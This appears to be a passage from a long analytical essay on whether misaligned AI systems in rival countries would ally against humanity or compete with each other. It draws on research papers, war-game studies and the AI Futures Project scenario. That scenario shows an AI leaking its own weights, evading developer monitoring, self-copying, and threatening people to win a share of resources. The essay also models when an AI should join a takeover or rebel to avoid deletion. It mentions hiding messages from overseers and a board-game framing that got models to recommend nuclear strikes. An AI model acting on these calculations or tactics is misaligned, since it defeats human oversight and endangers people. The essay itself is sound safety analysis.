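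A shared flaw could even make it harder for the two systems to cooperate. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that most AI research aims to build powerful agents that treat the world as a fixed source of feedback, and that an extremely capable system of this kind would probably not be cooperative. If developers in both countries take this approach, their systems may both be bad at working with others, including each other.

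### Shared habits without a lasting goal

All of this assumes that the systems have lasting goals, which today's models may lack. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an AI assistant as something like a character in a story. Pretraining teaches the model to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them. A model might then act like a schemer in one situation and a loyal employee in another, depending on which character the situation brought out. Redwood Research also thinks training could produce a patchwork of motives that together earn high scores, with no single goal behind them.

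*Utility Engineering* supports the opposite view. The largest models it tested had circular preferences, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. In open-ended questions, these models chose their most valued outcome more than 60% of the time. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reply in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a ranking to a fixed set of choices is easy, and that a better test is whether the choices still make sense when the outcomes change.

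They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent values should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one. The table shows how often each model's choices followed this rule across all seven versions.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
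| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |

The largest model was less coherent than the middle one, which casts doubt on the idea that stable values emerge with scale. The test is strict, since one small reversal among the seven versions counts as a failure. It also appears to leave out the original study's outcomes about self-preservation and power-seeking, so models could be more or less coherent on the subjects most relevant to a takeover. Every model did better on the test when it reasoned first. A system planning against its overseers would presumably reason about it, so its goals might be steadier than its quick answers suggest.

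Models can share habits without sharing goals. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) studied arbitrary choices, such as which colour a model names when asked for a random one. It found that patterns in the answers of one model family, OLMo 2, could predict which answers a separately trained family, Tulu 3, would settle on during post-training. The study chose the OLMo 2 pattern that best matched Tulu 3's early answers, so some of the match comes from that choice. Habits under pressure seem to vary more. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gave identical prompts to one frontier model from each of six developers. Some of the prompts pushed the models to act against their trained values. The models differed in how far they gave way and in what they did instead, such as refusing or offering an alternative.

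If the systems in rival states share only bad habits, much of the many-states reply no longer holds. Systems willing to break rules for whatever goal is in the prompt would not unite, because enemy armies would give them opposing goals. They could still fail together if they gave their commanders bad advice in the same crisis, or if they shared a tendency to escalate, which researchers look for by having models play rival states in war games. Such failures could kill a great many people, but none of the systems would be trying to hold power afterwards, and the surviving governments could switch them off.

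The reply could still hold in another form if just one capable system had a lasting goal and took control of other governments' AI systems by exploiting the weakness to manipulation that Petrova and Burden found. Its control would be less secure than an alliance, because a system tricked into turning against its government can be tricked into turning back, and a government that discovered the manipulation could warn the others.

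## Why AIs with different goals might ally against humans

Parties that want different things can still fight on the same side. The Soviet Union and the Western Allies defeated Germany together in 1945, and within a few years they were enemies. If misaligned AI systems in rival states could form a similar alliance, they would not need to share a goal. Each system would only have to expect to get more of what it wants by joining than by staying out.

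This argument usually comes up in reply to proposals to keep control of very capable AI systems by playing them off against each other. For example, one system could supervise another and be rewarded for reporting misconduct. Systems that do not care about humans would probably not care about each other either, so loyalty would not stop them from informing. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that they would ally anyway. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.) Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) makes the same claim about superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any person. Yudkowsky expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

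### Predicting a partner by reasoning alike

One argument in the essay is that very capable AI systems should reason alike wherever they come from, so each could predict the others by working out what it would do in their place. The reason is that for any goal and situation, some action has the best chance of success. People who reason well tend to agree on that action, while those who reason badly go wrong in many different ways.

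Suppose humans have arranged matters so that each system gains by reporting the others, but all of them would do better if none reported. Each system knows this, and also knows that the others are reasoning the same way, so if it decides to betray them, they will betray it. Each therefore decides to keep quiet, and the systems conspire without exchanging any messages. People cannot take part, because they cannot work out how the systems reason. The essay compares people to one of three suspects whom the police question separately. The other two are old friends who can guess each other's alibi. He cannot guess it, so his story looks like the lie, although nobody set out to harm him.

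This argument extends the reasoning about identical copies to systems that rival countries train separately. In the earlier example, a copy had to be about 71% sure that its twin would make the same choice. Identical weights make that confidence plausible, but high capability alone may not, because systems that reason equally well can be in different positions. For example, an American system that expects to overtake its Chinese rival in two months has a reason to wait. The Chinese system can foresee this too, so it has a reason to act now. The two could make opposite choices even if each predicted the other perfectly.

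A reader of the essay raised a more practical objection. Companies often run software as a service that answers a request and then discards the exchange. An AI that worked this way might plan five minutes of treatment for a patient in intensive care and, milliseconds later, check whether a building is stable, with no information about who had asked or whether anyone was watching. It would have little opportunity to think about distant allies. The reader did not claim this protection was complete. It would be weakest in the positions that matter most to the many-states reply, because a system that advises commanders through a crisis has to keep track of what happened an hour ago.

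### Reading a promise in another system's code

An AI that could inspect another's code could check whether the other would keep a deal. Yudkowsky imagines that people ask one AI to design microscopic machines and another to check the designs for danger. Secretly, the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment by examining the designer, it has a good reason to approve a dangerous design. Yudkowsky says that human-level intelligences could not do this. In his simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design, and the checker can see that this new system would divide the universe between them.

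Today's models are much harder to read than ordinary programs. Their behaviour comes from billions or trillions of weights, and Yudkowsky himself stresses how little anyone knows about what goes on inside them. Two AI systems would have the same difficulty reading each other until they became far better than people at interpreting weights. Systems in rival countries would also need to check that the weights they were shown were the ones in use. A Chinese system might show an American one the weights of a model that sincerely intended to keep its promise, while its data centres ran a different set.

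### Merging two goals into one

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, suggested a way to avoid inspecting an existing system. He began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on another, because managers and staff don't always do what the owners want. Two AI systems could merge without that cost. They would build a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then hand over everything they controlled. If *U*ᴀ and *U*ʙ measure how well an outcome serves each system, and *w* is the weight they agree for A, the new AI would maximise

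*U* = *w* × *U*ᴀ + (1 − *w*) × *U*ʙ

The two systems would have to check the new AI only once, while building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving which code an existing AI was running. He concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

Two AIs could find it hard to agree on how much weight a new AI should give each of their goals. Suppose both want the same resources and value them in proportion to the amount. If A's goal has a weight *w* of 0.6 and B's has 0.4, each unit of resources adds more to the weighted total when spent on A's goal, so the new AI spends everything on A's goal. B would never agree to that. If each system's value instead grows with the square root of its share, the new AI divides resources in the ratio *w*² to (1 − *w*)², which gives A about 69% and B 31%. Systems that value resources proportionally would have to write a fixed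 division into the deal or draw lots for the whole.

Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite their own goals. A group of them could all adopt the same combined goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done it. He noted that this process might stop when only two groups were left, since there would be no third party to check them. American and Chinese systems would be in that position if they had combined into one bloc each.

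In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. He was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had hoped that the same laws would protect human property and so let people live safely among far more capable machines. Dai also thought that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could not easily merge with one that does not, which would put the first AI at a disadvantage if merging turned out to be an important way to compete. This difficulty might also keep some misaligned AIs out of an alliance, since an AI can have aims its developers would reject and still accept being shut down.

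### Negotiating faster than people can

No current AI system has shown that it can predict a rival's choices well enough to risk its existence on the prediction, verify another model's promise by inspecting its weights, or build a successor with goals it has chosen. Developers sometimes average the weights of related models, but they cannot use this to choose the resulting model's goals.

*A Common-Sense Case* finds these mechanisms plausible but unnecessary, because powerful groups that hate each other already cooperate to exploit weaker ones. It argues that they can do this because the powerful communicate more easily with each other than with the weak. Each round of talks gives a party another chance to defend its interests, so the parties that talk the most have the most influence over the deal.

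The essay illustrates this with a tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations both want to colonise. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other in return for protection. The offer is valuable, but the two nations meet each other many times before the next meeting with the tribe. One of them hints at the offer to gain an advantage in another dispute. The other works out the plan and makes its rival a better offer, which may concern trade or territory the tribe has never heard of. The nations then divide the tribe's land between them. Humans who tried to win one AI's loyalty with an offer could lose out in the same way, especially if the AIs hid messages to each other in ordinary text.

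This mechanism needs the least new technology. Models already exchange text far faster than people do, and in AISI's cybersecurity challenge, later agents used accounts that an earlier one had left for them. But those agents were working on the same challenge, which is very different from bargaining over who will control two countries.

Rivalry between states could also let humans communicate with an AI faster than a foreign AI could. A system in an American command post would talk to American officers all day and might never have any contact with its Chinese counterpart, particularly if both ran on networks without internet connections. Diplomacy might give the two systems a way to reach each other. In one ending of *AI 2027*, delegates at a summit between the two countries rely on AI advice through earpieces and laptops, so the AIs steer the talks on both sides. The Chinese system later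 makes a secret offer to the American one, perhaps by putting hints in its public writing that only another AI would understand.

### The comparison with rival colonial powers

Colonial history gives the essay some support. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers that distrusted one another agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler took part. In 1900 eight powers sent troops to China to put down the Boxer Rebellion. Their alliance did not require lasting friendship or a shared aim, and two of them, Russia and Japan, were at war with each other less than four years later.

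Another reader objected that this gets the history mostly wrong. Colonisers rarely cooperated and usually competed and fought, and native peoples took sides. The essay's author asked how often the colonised had ended up better off as a result. The reader replied that outcomes varied greatly. The Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, probably in part because of which colonisers they allied with. Siam, now Thailand, is a clearer case. It stayed independent between British and French colonies, partly because the two empires found a buffer useful, although it gave up a good deal of territory.

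Rivalry between empires saved some weaker peoples, but not most. Humans could also lose control to AI systems that never formed an alliance, just as many peoples lost their land to empires that were fighting each other. But colonisers had a secure home across the sea, whereas the AI systems would run on servers in the countries they were trying to overthrow, where people would control the power supply, at least at first.

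The same reader thought the essay had ignored the most likely case, in which some AI systems are partly aligned. Those systems could form a coalition around their shared, partial concern for people. The misaligned systems might then band together in response, much as Germany and Japan did in the Second World War. The author accepted that this was a stronger argument than the one he had set out to answer. If the argument is right, an alliance of misaligned systems would face an alliance of humans and partly aligned AIs.

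### When joining pays

Whether a system joins depends on what it stands to gain. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, treats the risk of AI aggression as a comparison between the value of cooperating with humans and the value of rebelling, counting both success and failure. If failure leaves a system with nothing, it should join when

chance of success × value of its share > value of staying put

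Suppose that a takeover has a 30% chance of succeeding, that the winners divide everything equally, and that a system that stays out is guaranteed 1% of all resources. Controlling everything is worth 100. Some systems value resources in proportion to their share, so half is worth 50. For others, value grows with the square root of their share, so half is worth 70.7 and 1% is worth 10.

| How value grows | Number of partners | Value of joining | Value of staying out | Does it join? |
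|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the share | 1 | 15 | 1 | Yes |
| In proportion to the share | 9 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| With the square root of the share | 1 | 21.2 | 10 | Yes |
| With the square root of the share | 9 | 9.5 | 10 | No |

A square-root system is cautious because it already has a tenth of what it could ever want and will not risk that for a small share of the rest. It would join an alliance of up to eight members, including itself, while a proportional system would join one of up to 29.

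In the table, the chance of success stays at 30% however many systems join, but new partners would usually raise it. Existing members should welcome a newcomer only if it raises the chance of success enough to make up for their smaller shares. For an alliance of two systems with proportional values, a third member would have to raise the chance from 30% to at least 45%. For two cautious systems, about 37% would be enough. An alliance would therefore tend to recruit only the systems it needed. The many-states reply works only if the alliance needs systems in every major state, which is most plausible if each system controls something the others cannot work around, such as the communications of a nuclear-armed country.

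Humans can change this calculation by offering systems more for staying out of the alliance. A proportional system with one partner would turn down the alliance for a secure share above 15%, and one with nine partners would do so for a share above 3%. A cautious system with one partner would accept anything above 4.5%. Offering ten systems 3% each would commit 30% of everything. The offers also have to be credible. If a system thinks there is only an even chance that humans will keep their promise, the 15% offer has to double to 30%, and the 4.5% offer has to quadruple to 18%.

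Shulman suggested building systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and making credible commitments to narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it gets by rebelling successfully. Redwood Research's later proposal to satisfy AI preferences that require few resources follows the same logic. *A Common-Sense Case* is pessimistic about such offers, because a human promise of a few more paperclips looks trivial beside another AI's promise of a star system. But the other AI's promise is worth something only if the takeover succeeds and that AI keeps its word.

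The example also assumes that a system is safe if it stays out of the alliance. A system that expects its developer to delete it next month has almost nothing to lose, so it might join even if the alliance has a very small chance of success. Threatening to delete misaligned systems could therefore deter those that expect to be left alone but push those that expect to be discovered to rebel.

### A scenario with an American and a Chinese system

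AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) tells a story about such an alliance. It is a variation on the group's *AI 2027* with two main changes in assumptions: three American companies are nearly level in the race to build advanced AI, and a misaligned system called Agent-4 resists when its developer becomes suspicious.

In the story, Chinese hackers steal an early American model, and a Chinese developer adapts it into its own system, Deep-1. Later in 2027, Agent-4, a misaligned system that helps run cybersecurity at its American developer, expects to be found out and lets the hackers steal its weights too. The Chinese developer has Deep-1, which is also misaligned, study the stolen copy with few restrictions. The two systems evade the developer's monitoring, talk, and agree to combine in something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands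 of copies of both working throughout the company. Deep-1 improves so much that the developer renames it Deep-2.

Both governments soon stop using Agent-4, but by then it has copied itself to computers around the world. It publishes its weights in November and writes to leaders in several dozen countries, promising to free them from dependence on the United States. Washington responds by offering to share 15% of its AI computing power with countries that accept inspections. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India, Brazil, Iran and Pakistan, refuse and begin to use Agent-4. Many later let it run targeting for drones and missiles. It hacks into military software in others, although neither it nor Deep-2 gets into any country's nuclear command system.

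Even with all this, the two systems give themselves only a 10% chance of taking over, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. In December Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, but the United States retaliates without escalating further. Agent-4 and Deep-2 then offer Elara-3, an aligned American system, a deal backed by the threat of conventional and biological weapons. They would leave Earth alone if Elara-3 agreed to divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 would get 50%, Agent-4 would get 25%, and Elara-3 would look after the other 25% for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House, which accepts the deal.

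The joining condition shows why the two misaligned systems would settle. If they attempted a takeover with a 10% chance of success and kept the same two-to-one split, Agent-4's expected share of all resources would be 3.3% and Deep-2's would be 6.7%. The deal offers them several times more.

The American choice is harder to explain. If the United States kept everything whenever a takeover failed, fighting would give it a 90% chance of the whole, worth 90 on the earlier scale. A secure quarter is worth only 25 to a proportional chooser and 50 to a cautious one. The deal makes sense only if the war would do enormous damage, or if people consider a quarter of the universe almost as good as all of it. Both reasons appear in the story. AI Futures Project also says the misaligned systems ask for more than their strength would justify, and can do so because they fear destruction less than humans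 do.

The story makes the alliance easier to form than it might be in reality. Deep-1 is descended from a stolen American model, so it is related to Agent-4, and the second theft puts both systems inside the same company, so they don't have to find each other across hostile networks. The systems in the other countries are copies of Agent-4, so it doesn't have to negotiate with a dozen unrelated systems. The alliance includes China's leading AI and copies of Agent-4 in more than a dozen states, yet it expects to lose a war against the United States, its allies and one aligned system. This supports the scaling objection, although humanity gives up three-quarters of space.

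A story like this is an argument about what each party would have reason to do next, not evidence that any of it will happen. The writers chose every event and number, and the lead author explored the branch in which the deal holds largely because it was easier to model than a world war. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo finds the sequence of upheaval and treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, but says that similar things often happen in the group's tabletop exercises.

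### Making a deal that neither side can break

Every alliance in these arguments faces the commitment problem, because each party would gain by breaking the deal later and cannot prove that it will not. According to AI Futures Project, the best policy for both Agent-4 and Deep-2 is to cooperate while each benefits, then defect as soon as one can seize power alone.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 stay allied at first because neither could stand up to the United States without the other. Agent-4 has better ideas about how to build AI, while Deep-2 has far more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government. This arrangement is fragile even within the story. By the end of October, Deep-2 is nearly as capable as Agent-4, and the Chinese developer has switched Agent-4 off. Deep-2 could have ended the alliance then, and it has a reason to continue mainly because Agent-4 goes on to gain influence in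 other countries.

Dependence cannot protect the later deal with Elara-3, because the balance of power is changing too fast. Elara-3 might soon be capable enough to defeat the other two, or they might acquire decisive weapons first. The parties therefore start with crude measures that anyone can inspect. They shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast cables between the remaining chips and impose heavy surveillance. These measures are too costly to last, so the three systems also design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce both a public arms-control treaty and their secret division of space. AI Futures Project compares this to citizens who accept a government because it stops their neighbours from robbing them. Making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes most of a year.

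Consensus-1 comes from *AI 2027*, where it appears in both endings. In one, an American and a Chinese system with different misaligned goals design it together and tell their governments that it will serve both countries. It actually serves a compromise between the two systems, and it later kills nearly everyone. In the other, a misaligned Chinese system betrays China by making a deal with an aligned American one, which reports the talks to Washington. This ending and the 2026 story both count against the claim that humans could never take part in such bargains. In both, the American government takes part through an aligned system that negotiates for it, while other governments do not know what their own systems have agreed to.

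The two sides would replace their old AI systems with the new one at the same pace, so that cheating became steadily more dangerous. In an example from *AI 2027*, a side that breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete would have to fight the 30% of its own machines that already run the new AI, as well as all of its opponent's machines. If each side began with 100 units of strength, the side that cheated would have 70 units against 130.

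The protection is weaker when the sides are unequal. Let the stronger side have *S* times the strength of the weaker one, and let *r* be the fraction of machines that both have replaced. The stronger side can still win by cheating if

*S*(1 − *r*) > 1 + *Sr*, or *r* < (*S* − 1) / 2*S*

A side with twice the strength of its rival could therefore cheat and win until a quarter of the machines had changed over. This assumes that strength depends only on the number of machines, but it shows why the early months would be the most dangerous. *AI 2027* suggests replacing the most important chips first, which would shorten that period.

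The plan depends on building an AI that reliably does what its designers intend. *AI 2027* says this is "impossible today" and would become easy once someone had worked out how to align superintelligences. Redwood Research's doubts about whether a misaligned system could shape its successor also apply here. In the 2026 story, when Consensus-1 first runs on most of the world's AI chips, even the systems that designed it are not entirely sure it will honour the deal, though it eventually does.

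In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen accepts that rival systems could have good reasons to cooperate but doubts that they could carry out the bargain. A weaker system could not tell whether a stronger one had slipped its own goals into the design. To cover that risk, the weaker system might demand a share so large that the stronger one would refuse. The systems would also have to extract their values from their own weights before they could combine them. Gatlen puts the chance that extraction would take an advanced system more than a year at about 90%, though he says this figure rests on intuition. During that time, humans might become suspicious, or another developer might build a more capable system.

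Gatlen suggests a simpler deal that doesn't require the systems to combine their values. Suppose that a fight would destroy both systems half the time, leave the stronger one in control 40% of the time and leave the weaker one in control 10% of the time. If they instead drew lots, with an 80% chance that the stronger system survives and a 20% chance that the weaker one does, each would double its chance of survival. But the loser would have to accept deletion. Only a third party more powerful than both could enforce that, and Gatlen points out that none would exist. Dai raised the same problem in 2008 when he asked who would check the last two groups. Without a way to enforce the deal, the two systems might decide that fighting was safer.

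## Why AIs in rival states might compete instead

An AI may prefer not to partner with systems it expects to fight later. If two misaligned systems want the same resources for incompatible purposes, each threatens the other as well as the humans around it. Every new system from a foreign developer is then another competitor, and possibly a stronger one.

### Acting before a stronger rival appears

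A misaligned AI could use extra time to gather resources, win people's trust and correct its mistakes. But other AIs appear and improve in the same period. A simple model weighs these effects against each other. Let *P*(*t*) be the chance that the AI could overpower humans if it acted at time *t*, and *N*(*t*) the number of equally strong AIs, including itself, that would then fight over the result. If each is equally likely to win that fight, the AI's chance of ending up in control is

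*S*(*t*) = *P*(*t*) / *N*(*t*)

Suppose *P* starts at 1% and doubles every year until it reaches 100%, while *N* starts at one and grows by 50% a year. The AI should wait about six and a half years, until *P* stops growing, and then act at once. Its overall chance is then nearly 7%, and each new rival would only lower it. If the two growth rates are swapped, the overall chance falls by a quarter every year, so the AI does best to act immediately, although it will fail 99 times in 100. An AI that improves slowly would therefore rebel early, whatever value *P* started at.

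The same choice can arise within a single year. Suppose an AI would succeed 10% of the time if it acted now and 50% of the time if it could wait four quarters. In each quarter there is a chance *r* that a stronger rival ends its opportunity, so waiting is worth

0.5 × (1 − *r*)⁴

If the risk is 40% a quarter, waiting is worth 6.5%, so the AI acts now. If the risk is 20%, waiting is worth 20.5%, so the AI waits. Acting and waiting are equally good when the risk is about 33%. This assumes that a failed rebellion is no worse than a missed chance. An AI that humans would otherwise leave alone has something to lose, so it would need better odds before acting, as it would when deciding whether to join an alliance.

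An AI may also compete with its own successor, because developers replace their models often and a new version may have slightly different goals. Developers are likely to soon retrain or replace a model still in testing, so it has the most reason to hurry when it has the least power. If this argument is right, people should see many weak rebellions before a serious one. The break-ins that Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI reported in 2026 are poor examples of such rebellions, because the models seem to have been pursuing the tasks testers had set.

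One reply is that an AI has no need to hurry if its successor will have the same goal. If replacement is the only danger, and each successor inherits the goal and the same prospects with probability *s*, the risk per quarter falls from *r* to *r*(1 − *s*). Even with a 40% risk of replacement, a 50% chance of inheritance lowers the effective risk to 20%, so the AI waits. But a successor does not help an AI with an indexical goal, such as keeping itself running. The pressure from abroad also remains, because a system that a rival country trains separately is not a successor.

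Fear of a rival could also break up an existing alliance. Suppose two AIs would each have a 50% chance of final control if both waited until humans were beaten. If one attacks the other early, the attacker's chance is 51% and the victim's is 10%. If both attack, each has a 20% chance. Attacking is better whatever the other does, so both attack and both end up worse off. But an AI gains only one percentage point by attacking a partner that waits. If the attack had more than about a 2% chance of alerting humans and ruining the attacker's plans, each AI would do better to wait if the other also waited. The stability of the alliance therefore depends on how large an advantage a first strike would bring, which might be large if one AI could disable the other's data centres in a single cyberattack.

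### Competing through law and trade

Misaligned AIs might also compete without violence. An AI that wants more resources could do paid work, trade and invest. Conquest is attractive to an AI that is stronger than everyone else combined, but when no agent dominates, conquest is risky and destroys much of what the winner hoped to gain.

Suppose System A would win a war against System B 60% of the time, and the war would destroy a fifth of what they were fighting over. If the total is worth 100, fighting is worth 48 to A and 32 to B. Any peaceful division that gives A between 48 and 68 is better for both than fighting. This is true even if the systems don't like each other or share any goals.

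AIs might also have reasons to respect human property. Today's best model will soon be obsolete, and if AIs helped take everything from humans who could no longer compete, newer AIs might do the same to them. Similarly, if a government confiscated the savings of everyone over 80, younger people would expect to lose theirs at the same age.

On this argument, a party that is much weaker than the others can expect only a small share. If AIs would win a war against humans 99% of the time, and the war would destroy 1% of everything, both sides would prefer peace only if humans got between 1% and 2% of the total. People could still be far richer than today if AI made the economy thousands of times larger. Supporters of the argument think this could be a good outcome for humanity. Critics reply that AIs would then control nearly the whole future, and that humans with nothing to sell would depend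 on laws that AIs enforced.

The argument also assumes that AIs can own property and make contracts that courts will enforce. At present they cannot, and their developers may retrain or delete them at any time. A misaligned AI in that position has no lawful way to protect its goals, however well it does its job.

Even if a country gave its AIs such rights, those rights would be much less secure abroad. No court can compel both Washington and Beijing to respect a contract between their military systems, and either government could ban the trade the contract depended on. The balance of power might also change before the deal was complete, which brings back the commitment problem. Law and trade therefore offer more to AIs that work under one government than to the systems of nuclear rivals, which the many-states reply depends on.

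### A coalition around human interests

A reader replying to *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* proposed a coalition of partly aligned AIs. This coalition would have one advantage over an alliance of misaligned AIs, because its members would have human interests in common. Misaligned AIs with unrelated goals would ally only out of necessity and might turn on each other after winning, as the reader thinks Germany and Japan would have done had they won the Second World War.

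A little geometry shows how this could work. Picture each goal as an arrow of length 1, and measure the agreement between two goals by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical goals and 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose each partly aligned system agrees with humans to degree *a*, and let *ρ* be the agreement between the parts of the two systems' goals that humans do not share. The agreement between the systems is then

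*a*² + (1 − *a*²) × *ρ*

If *a* is 0.7 and the unintended parts are unrelated, each system agrees with humans to degree 0.7 and with the other system to degree 0.49, so humans are the natural centre of the coalition. But if the correlation *ρ* between the unintended parts is above *a* / (1 + *a*), which is about 0.41 here, the systems agree with each other more than with humans. Correlated misalignment could then undermine the coalition even if every system in it cared a good deal about people.

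Whether the systems compete also depends on which people they care about. Systems loyal to opposing countries could be in conflict over Taiwan while agreeing that they need to avoid a nuclear war. Partly aligned systems could, however, propose an alliance openly to their own governments, whereas misaligned systems would have to hide theirs from the people supervising them. The governments would still have to allow dealings with an enemy's AI, and they might well refuse in a crisis.

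### What states tell their systems to want

States that put AI into their armed forces want it to help them defeat their rivals. They can train it against simulated enemies, give it secret reports on real ones and instruct it to protect national interests. A system with no lasting goal of its own might then compete for the state it serves.

Simulated crises give some idea of how readily models compete. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

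On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement, and both models chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers that ranked them.

| Model | Games at or above a limited nuclear strike | Games at or above a threat to destroy cities | Games reaching all-out nuclear war | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
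|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0–4 | 6–2 |

In 95% of the games, at least one side chose an action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike. The ranking places two threats above a limited strike, so this figure may include games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, though newspapers tend to describe it as nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

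The effect of deadlines fits the argument about early rebellion. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2, the most cautious of the three models, was usually restrained and lost every game against the other two. When the scenario set a final turn, it reached the level of nuclear use in every game and won most of them. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, including one in which the government faced destruction, so the scenarios may account for some of the change.

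Having the same weights did not guarantee cooperation in the games between copies, where the prompts put them on opposite sides. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear options on the fourth turn, and one of them chose several tactical nuclear strikes on the fifth. Their game ended two turns later. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and went no further than warning that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Each pair played only once, in different scenarios, and the prompts described the opponent as a hostile leader, so the copies had little reason to suspect they were facing themselves.

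*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes similar behaviour in earlier war games run by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which all five models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. The paper also describes a test in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States. The country a model is assigned can evidently affect how it behaves, whichever country its developer is from.

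The language of the prompt may matter too. Hannah Waight and colleagues found that models gave answers friendlier to a government that controls its country's press when prompted in that country's language (cited in League and Dawson, 2026, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*). A Chinese command system that worked entirely in Chinese might therefore be biased towards the Chinese government without being trained to be, though nobody has shown that such a bias affects a model's strategy.

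### How much of the rivalry comes from the game

Payne's rules favoured escalation. The side that chose the more extreme action usually gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. An all-out nuclear attack led to mutual destruction only if both sides launched one on the same turn. The prompts also encouraged escalation. One included a warning that the state would lose its allies if it backed down, and another described "decisive nuclear action" as necessary for survival. A model that escalated under these conditions may simply have understood what the game rewarded.

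Payne also added random accidents, which replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one 5% to 15% of the time. A critique posted online, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that the totals mix them with the models' own choices. The distinction matters most for all-out nuclear war, which models reached three times. Only Gemini did so deliberately. GPT-5.2 did so twice by accident, although it had already chosen extreme actions that the accidents made worse.

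League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a very different result when they let AI players set their own aims. In their scenario, two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, had a long-running border dispute. In the first version, the players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided both war and demonstrations. In the third, the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

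They ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list, which could explain part of the difference from Payne's results. But if the instruction to win was the main cause, much of the rivalry between AI systems would come from the governments that deploy them. Governments could also easily cause it by accident, since a general who asks an AI for a plan to win a border dispute gives it much the same instruction.

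Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models could also pick up a habit of escalation from writing about nuclear weapons. Nuclear strategists have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. If American and Chinese models both learned this habit, they would share a flaw that set them against each other. Payne tested no Chinese models, so his games do not show whether both have it.

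Role-play also changes what a model will do. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about whether to launch a nuclear attack. When the researchers presented the decision as a move in a board game, all nine models took part. Results from games may therefore exaggerate how readily models would recommend an attack in a real crisis, but they may be a fair guide to what an officer would get by calling a real plan an exercise.

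Panda and Reddie think that games played only by AI reveal a good deal about models and little about how people would fight a war. That matters less here because the models are the subject. A greater problem is that Payne's list of actions gave models no way to betray their own government or conspire with the other side's AI. His games therefore show that models compete hard when a prompt tells them to lead a state, but not whether a misaligned system with a lasting goal would sincerely compete or only pretend to while it looked for partners.

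### The socialist parties of 1914

The Second International, an association of socialist and labour parties, is a historical comparison. Its members believed that workers had more in common with one another than with the rulers of their own countries, and before 1914 they repeatedly promised to oppose a European war. When war came, most of the large parties backed their governments. Germany's Social Democratic members of parliament voted 78 to 14 in private to support war spending, and the next day all voted for it in public. French socialists joined the wartime government. But socialists in Serbia and Russia refused to vote for war spending.

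The German party feared both a Russian invasion and suppression by the state if it resisted. Misaligned AIs in rival armies could face similar pressures. Each might expect to be destroyed if the enemy won, and to be replaced by its own government if it refused to help. In that case, even a shared impersonal goal might not be enough to unite them.

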